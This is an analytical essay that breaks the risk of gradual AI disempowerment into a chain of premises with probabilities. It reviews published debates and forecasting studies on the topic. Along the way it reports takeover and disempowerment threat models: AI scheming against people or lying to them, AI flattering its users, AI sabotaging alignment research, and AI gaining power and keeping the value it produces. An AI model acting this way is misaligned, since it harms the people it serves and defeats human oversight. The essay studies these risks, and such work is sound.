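The stepwise estimate below uses invented numbers to illustrate the views of two hypothetical people, one who is worried about gradual disempowerment and one who is doubtful but doesn't dismiss it. Each percentage assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Worried | Running product | Doubtful | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, AI does most of the work that people are now paid to do | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
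| 2. No AI takeover or coup comes before people lose their influence | 70% | 63% | 70% | 49% |
| 3. By 2085, human influence has fallen sharply despite ownership, taxes and votes | 60% | 38% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 4. Correction fails, and people have not regained their influence by 2100 | 60% | 23% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5. The loss is permanent | 70% | 16% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 80% | 13% | 50% | 0.5% |

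Here, the third premise means that voters, officials and owners, taken together, can no longer change what most large companies and governments do. This excludes a future in which a few billionaires remain firmly in charge. An estimate that included such a future would cover a broader risk.

That choice matters a great deal for views like the one in *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, an online post that models the effects of AI replacing workers. In the post's simulation, the time for effective intervention runs out around 2027, and the post puts the probability that current trends lead to stable autocracy at more than 50%. Premise 3 is false if an autocrat still controls the machines, so even a reader who accepted the whole post might give a low total in the table.

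The worried person's total is 26 times the doubtful person's. Their estimates for premises 3 and 4 each differ by a factor of three, which together makes a factor of nine, and the other four premises account for the remaining factor of 2.9. If the two people agreed about how fast AI will replace workers, almost all of their disagreement would remain.

Critch's published figures can be roughly compared with the same list. They give a 65% chance of getting past the first few AGI systems without extinction, close to the 70% here, and imply a 77% chance of extinction after that. To reach 77% with the other five premises, he would have to give them an average probability of about 95%. His figure is for extinction and he reached it by another method, so he may reject this list. But a reader who finds 77% too high could ask him about each of the five premises.

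### Where the published disagreements fall

The discussion that followed the online post of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues is mostly about premises 3 and 4. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that society may depend on human labour to keep it aligned with people. He thought the likely result was that a few humans would gain power, or that misaligned AI would, and not that everyone would be gradually disempowered. He expected three things to hold:

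- AI systems will be honest enough that their makers can prevent serious lying and tampering if they want to.
- No powerful society will give AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before people are confident that the systems share human values.
- No war will break out that threatens to destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

Roger argued that if these conditions hold, the owners of capital will still be human, and they will know what their AI systems are doing and be able to redirect them. He also argued that politicians will then be able to change a system that has obviously bad results. But he thought the conditions might fail. He guessed a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them, and a 10% chance of serious lying even without scheming. He agreed that if one of the conditions failed, feedback would make it hard to restore.

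One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without a takeover, even if none of the three conditions fully broke down. Companies can do a lot of harm without telling outright lies. AI systems can gain decision-making power in practice without gaining legal rights, because oversight is difficult and firms compete. The co-author added that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing. A chief executive who notices a harmful practice can stop it at one firm, but that does little if every competitor continues.

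Roger was not persuaded, because today's companies still mostly serve their shareholders, even when the shareholders know very little. He asked for something close to a list of premises, a simple story in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

Splitting premise 3 by whether all three conditions hold puts numbers on the dispute. Suppose both sides give a 70% chance that they all hold, and a 70% chance of a sharp fall in influence if any of them fails. If someone on Roger's side gives a 5% chance of a sharp fall when the conditions hold, premise 3 comes to about 25%. If someone on the other side gives 50%, it comes to 56%. These inputs are invented too, but they nearly reproduce the gap between 20% and 60% in the table. The whole difference comes from whether human owners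 and politicians would keep control if AI were honest, had no legal rights and had not drawn anyone into a world war. Davidson also doubts this premise, and in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated".

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised an objection that also applies to premise 4. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could easily make each AI system do what its designers intend. People who own capital could then have AI representatives that serve their interests well, and might keep roughly their original share of influence without any grand agreement. A co-author answered that this depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If coordination is easy, people with good AI advisers may be fine, but if it is hard, they could foresee the danger and still fail to avoid it.

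Another commenter worried that AI advisers can't supply good judgement to people who don't want it. An official who asks an assistant for the standard procedure will get it, even if following it is a terrible idea. This is a reason to give premise 4 a higher probability than the quality of the available advice alone would justify. Correction may still work in some places, since some governments and voters do listen.

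Premises 5 and 6 also have critics. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader counts Roger and Greenblatt among those who see a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". Another thinks disempowerment is fine if a better and smarter system takes over from humans, which implies a low probability for premise 6. The superforecasters gave 40% to a similar premise about misaligned AI and Carlsmith gave it 95%, so the 50% and 80% here may be too close together.

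### Why premises 3 and 4 are hard to separate

People correct a loss of influence by using the influence they have left. The doubtful person gives premise 3 only 20%, presumably because they expect strong resistance and a low loop gain. But if human influence has fallen sharply by 2085, that expectation was probably wrong, and their estimate for premise 4 should reflect this.

Suppose the doubtful person thinks there is a 25% chance that feedback is strong and a 75% chance that it is weak. With strong feedback, influence falls sharply 65% of the time, and correction then fails 80% of the time. With weak feedback, those figures are 5% and 10%. The probability of premise 3 is then 20%, as in the table. Averaged over all futures, the chance that correction would fail is 27.5%. But feedback is strong in 81% of the futures in which influence has fallen, so the probability of premise 4 should be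 about 67%.

Replacing 20% with 67% raises the doubtful person's total from 0.5% to 1.6%. The increase comes from following the rule that each estimate must assume the earlier premises are true, not from a more pessimistic view of how the world works. That rule is much harder to follow for 2085 than for a cooling pump. It would help to ask the same person directly how likely it is, if the first two premises are true, that influence will fall sharply and still not have recovered by 2100. The table implies 4%, and the calculation with feedback implies 13%. Someone who answers 15% has a reason to revise the 20% for premise 4.

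### What the list is useful for

Changing one premise at a time shows which discoveries would matter. If everyone became certain that AI would do most paid work by 2070, the worried person's total would rise only from 13% to 14%, and the doubtful person's from 0.5% to 0.7%. Faster progress could lower both totals, because it might make an early takeover more likely and premise 2 less likely. One of Kulveit's co-authors accepted that rapid progress would be a good objection to the gradual scenario.

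Certainty about premise 3 would raise the totals to 21% and 2.5%. Researchers who want to narrow the disagreement should therefore spend less time on when AI will replace workers and more on what happens to governments and companies as it does. They could start with places or industries that are automating quickly, and check whether taxes, regulation and public services still respond to people who no longer earn much. Two projects that Duvenaud has described could each provide some of the evidence that premise 3 lacks. One is early work on an index of gradual disempowerment. The other is a plan to train language models only on text from before some date, such as 1950, and test their forecasts against what happened next.

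The list omits people losing their influence while still doing most of the work, and a war between states racing to build AI, so both totals are lower bounds at best. The largest omission may be inside premise 2. The co-author who replied to Roger said that gradual disempowerment interested him partly because it makes takeover more likely, much as an arms race does. In the worried person's column, 27% of all futures have AI doing most of the work and then a takeover or coup. If the earlier loss of human influence made a third of those possible, gradual disempowerment did serious damage in another 9% of all futures, which the 13% doesn't include.

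## Does a missing estimate mean the risk is lower or higher?

Hardly anyone has published a list of premises for gradual catastrophe with a probability on each. Someone could conclude that the risk is low, because researchers would have spelled out the steps by now if the danger were real, or that it is higher than people assume, because they overlook dangers they can't put numbers on.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

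odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the world is heading for a competitive or gradual catastrophe, and the evidence is the missing estimate. Someone who initially gives the claim a 10% probability starts with odds of 1 to 9.

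| Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 18 | about 5% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | about 18% |

The ratio would be one half only if a missing estimate were twice as likely in a safe world as in one heading for catastrophe. There is little reason to expect that, because overlapping routes, feedback loops and an unclear endpoint make forecasting difficult in both worlds. If the estimate had a 95% chance of being missing in the safe world and a 90% chance in the dangerous one, its absence would lower the 10% probability of catastrophe only to about 9.5%.

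The ratio could move much further from 1 if many people had looked hard for the steps and found none. Suppose a research team has a 20% chance of finding a convincing route to catastrophe if the danger is real, and a 2% chance of finding a convincing but wrong one if it isn't. If one team fails, the 10% falls to about 8%. If ten teams failed independently, it would fall to about 1.4%. So it matters who has looked for the steps and what they found.

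### Looking for the steps

Davidson did look into the risk. His main complaint in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues isn't concrete enough about how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems did what those people wanted. These people deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them cooperate. At worst, he thought, they could stay in a bunker while their AI delegates competed on their behalf, and still own the proceeds when they came out.

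Kulveit replied in the discussion that a few dozen people don't really control these institutions even now. A president or chief executive often serves the institution more than it serves them. British kings, for example, once set customs duties and spent the revenue, but today the tax authority collects money in the king's name and he has almost no say in it. Kulveit expects a government's AI to be loyal to the government as an institution, because loyalty to the president personally would amount to a dictatorship, and other people would fight it.

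A commenter pointed out that Britain's kings didn't lose power smoothly. Charles I was beheaded, his son James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France. If so, the monarchy is a better precedent for a few violent takeovers followed by peaceful surrenders. The commenter thought persuasion also played some part, since aristocrats read writers like Voltaire who argued against their privileges. That kind of influence is closer to what Kulveit and his co-authors fear from AI-made culture.

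One co-author answered Davidson's question more directly, saying that leaders might see the loss coming and accept it in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI takes over. The more leaders accept such a deal, the harder it becomes for the others to refuse it and still keep up. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct. Davidson objected that leaders could hand over control to AI that represents their interests. The co-author expected such AI to perform so much worse than less trustworthy AI that competition would discourage people from using it.

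Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, but he would call that a misalignment risk, so this dispute is partly about labels. If an estimate of misalignment risk already includes such cases, adding a separate estimate for gradual disempowerment would count them twice. But Carlsmith's estimate probably doesn't include them, because his premises require AI systems that seek power, and the AI in these cases doesn't have to.

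### Income and time

Davidson argued that human owners would keep the income from capital even if AI systems earned wages. He reasoned that competition among cheap copies should push those wages down to roughly the cost of running the systems, and that governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%.

Kulveit answered that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so people who live on investments depend more on the state than people who can also work. A co-author added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. He also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, so they were missing some of the biggest gains. Another participant replied that the rules that keep these people out also keep AI systems out. This seems right,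 so investment rules better explain how most people could lose out to a few rich investors than how everyone could lose out to AI.

Davidson would postpone most work on the problem until people can see it developing, because slow change leaves time to respond. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If these researchers made progress, better-aligned AI would speed up further progress, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be a takeover. They might also do neither, having no motive to solve the problem or to hide it. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this, but he accepts that slight misalignment might persist anyway, and that the gradual argument is most useful in such cases. Interruptions to AI progress could give people more time, and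 Jedlička observes that gradual scenarios assume there will be none.

Kulveit, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), describes how confidence in a later fix can mislead people. When he argues that automation will take away people's economic power, listeners reply that the state will redistribute income. When he argues that the state will need its citizens less, they reply that culture or democratic institutions will restrain it. When he raises culture, they point back to the economy or the state. He finds each answer reasonable alone, but declining reliance on people weakens all of these institutions at once. As for help from future AI, he expects the most capable systems to belong to companies and governments that already depend on weaker AI, not to ordinary people.

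This explains how a slow response could fail but doesn't show that it would. Davidson asked why institutions that start out serving people wouldn't help each other keep doing so, and a co-author answered only that they could easily influence each other for the worse.

Davidson then tried to write the missing story. In his version, about 20 companies build leading AI models, and several rival blocs of countries have their own. People prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them the truth. They adopt ideologies that excuse handing over more and more resources, such as the belief that AI systems deserve to succeed humanity. Leaders don't stop the process, partly because they won't die from it and partly because no country will let a rival's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify that it is keeping a promise. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that keeps more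 than 99% of the value it produces for its own purposes.

The sceptic found this more convincing than he had expected, although he thought change on that scale unlikely. In a second version, researchers have solved alignment, but companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and then come to believe their own products. He thought this version was coherent too, but not a large threat. He had looked for the steps and found a route he judged possible but improbable. That supports his tenfold comparison with other AI risks better than it supports dismissing the danger.

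### Vivid stories and vague ones

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, published in 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had worried about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They found the same error among professional forecasters. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone. The invasion supplied a cause that made the break easier to imagine.

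Readers of Critch's account of the production web may make the same mistake. After picturing companies that supply each other with everything they need, they may find human extinction easier to believe than if someone had simply asked them about it. Writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities gives some protection against this, which is a good reason to discount strong impressions formed from prose. But stories about takeover can mislead in the same way, and people who multiply can underestimate the risk through the multiple-stage fallacy.

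The paper by Kulveit and colleagues is also fairly abstract, so vivid detail probably isn't what persuades its readers. One commenter on Kulveit's post asked for complete, detailed examples of how events might go. Another had written such a story and put the chance of anything roughly like it at 0.1%. The total risk could be higher, because other stories could also end in catastrophe. If there were 50 mutually exclusive stories, each with a 0.1% chance, the total would be 5%, but someone would have to show that there are 50.

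In the discussion of Davidson's post, a reader described the gradual argument as "indefinite pessimism". The reader thought its vagueness about what will go wrong made it more robust than an argument that depends on one particular failure. A co-author compared it to playing chess against a master, where you can predict who will win without predicting the moves. The prediction works in chess because there are records of many games between strong and weak players, but there is no such record for societies that have stopped needing people. The closest evidence the co-author offered is that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large share of their citizens. This is consistent with the idea that being needed protects people, but those governments also had other reasons for restraint, so it is hard to know how much protection would disappear if people were no longer needed.

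### What published totals leave out

A missing estimate can also make people underestimate the total risk. Suppose an official adding up the dangers of AI has 5% for takeover and no estimate for gradual catastrophe, and so counts the latter as zero. The total is then 5%. With the figures from the worked estimate above, it would be 5.5% using the doubtful person's 0.5%, or 18% using the worried person's 13% (ignoring the different deadlines). The official's total is too low in both cases, but without an estimate the official can't tell by how much.

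Neglect could make the danger itself larger if researchers and funders mostly work on risks they can measure. Kulveit's post supports part of this argument. He writes that careers, funding and professional networks in AI safety have developed around other ways of thinking about the risk, and that probably fewer than ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously. But he blames incentives and discomfort, not the lack of a number. Some commenters gave simpler explanations, such as people having little time to read and the scenario sounding unlikely in summary. Nobody in the exchange measured whether risks with numerical estimates get more attention. The 2026 study of 272 experts is some evidence against wholesale neglect, since it listed about as many experts under loss of human agency as under AI pursuing its own goals.

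Forecasters can partly correct an incomplete total by adding an allowance for what they left out, as Carlsmith did. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives more examples from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, which brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. One sceptic worked through Carlsmith's series of questions and got about a hundredth of the overall probability they had already given. They explained that they had been "hedging up" because the events were so far away and they disliked forecasting zero, and they then halved their overall figure from 0.2% to 0.1%. Another sceptic raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns.

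So an overall forecast can allow for risks that nobody has modeled, and adding a full estimate of gradual catastrophe to a forecast that already does this could count some of the risk twice. But these two allowances covered ignorance in general. Neither forecaster had estimated the probability of a gradual loss of influence, and the question they were answering mostly excluded it.

### A century or a thousand years

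The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion. A rich humanity with no influence over its future wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, at least for a while. The estimate fell even though the participant was no more confident that people would stay in charge.

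The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts, and the concerned participants were all experts. Both groups read, forecast and debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Another survey asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of at least half the world's population, and very low well-being, meaning an average life-satisfaction score below 4 out of 10 in the median country (the score was about 5.7 at the time).

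| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Any of the wider outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The sceptics' estimate was about 60 times larger for a wider outcome with the same deadline, and about four times larger again when the deadline was extended to 1,000 years. They thought the wider outcomes were more likely to begin after 2100 than before, while the concerned group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

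The narrow question therefore left out most of what the sceptics feared, but much of that wasn't gradual disempowerment. The wider outcome they thought most likely before 2100, at 4%, was very low well-being caused by people deliberately misusing AI, for example to run a global surveillance state. The closest item to gradual catastrophe was very low well-being that nobody intended, caused by misaligned AI, accidents or "other decentralized effects on society". The sceptics gave it 2.5% and the concerned group 1%.

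The sceptics gave unintended misery by 2100 a higher probability than the concerned group did, which reverses their usual positions. The sceptics thought it more than 100 times as likely as AI intentionally causing extinction, to which they gave 0.02%. The concerned group gave intentional extinction 12% and thought it 12 times as likely as unintended misery. Someone who took the sceptics' 0.12% as their view of AI risk in general would miss this reversal. But the misery item covers misalignment and accidents as well as slow social change, so the share that belongs to gradual catastrophe is unknown. It also leaves out people who are comfortable but powerless, since they would probably score above 4.

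Another question came closer to measuring a loss of influence, asking participants when they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Yet both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics attributed the long delay to the tasks that would remain, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that people would choose not to deploy the technology widely.

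A forecast that stops at 2100 therefore misses the period when a typical sceptic expects people to lose their leading role. Some participants didn't consider displacement bad, so expecting it isn't the same as expecting a catastrophe. Many also stressed that they had little confidence in predictions so far ahead, and 2450 is only a rough way of saying "not soon".

More detailed premises might not have changed the sceptics' minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to doubt that multi-step theoretical arguments help much in predicting the future, and they gave more weight to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group trusted such theoretical arguments more. A commenter suggested that this difference may come from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past,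 while a sceptic can point to what has happened so far.

### Are the existing numbers reliable?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the comparison's assumption so far that an estimate of takeover risk is more informative than no estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids with physics and records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction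 from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can be trusted on rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so badly overestimates rare dangers. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, reliably telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with the squared-error rule described earlier. Forecasters can try to allow for the chance that their own model is wrong, but no model can supply that chance, so their final estimate always includes a guess.

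Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They think governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates. One reader replied that uncertainty should also make them less sure of their own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

If they are right about the evidence, the numbers for takeover deserve much less trust than their format suggests, and the lack of a number for gradual catastrophe is only a small disadvantage. Carlsmith's steps still make his reasoning easier to examine, but they don't supply records or a theory. The critics object to using such probabilities in public policy, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise. The forecasts they recommend to governments include AI's effects on the labour market and military spending on AI. These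 forecasts could help with the early premises of a gradual scenario, such as how much paid work AI will do, but not with whether a loss of influence would be permanent.

### A lower estimate and a wider one

Someone who can't break a risk into steps may have reason to be less certain about its size without having reason to think it is small. Two forecasters might both give gradual catastrophe a 5% chance. One doesn't expect any realistic discovery to move that number outside 4–6%. The other thinks the risk is 1% if feedback between institutions is weak and 41% if it is strong, and gives weak feedback a 90% chance and strong feedback a 10% chance. The second forecaster's estimate also averages 5%, but it is much less certain.

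Widening an estimate can also change its average. Suppose a forecaster starts with a firm guess of 1%, then decides that 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible. The middle value is still 1%, but the average rises to 3.7%. To keep the average at 1%, the forecaster would have had to lower the middle value.

People disagree about which of these figures to report. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. But he argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty in the steps spans several orders of magnitude, and he prefers to stress that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. In the example with three values, the risk is likewise probably 1% or less, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 3.7%. Someone deciding today how much to spend on prevention would need the overall figure.

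If the decision can wait, the spread around each estimate matters too. Of the two forecasters who said 5%, the second would move to either 1% or 41% after a reliable study of how strongly the economy, culture and the state affect each other, while the study would be of little use to the first, who would stay close to 5%.
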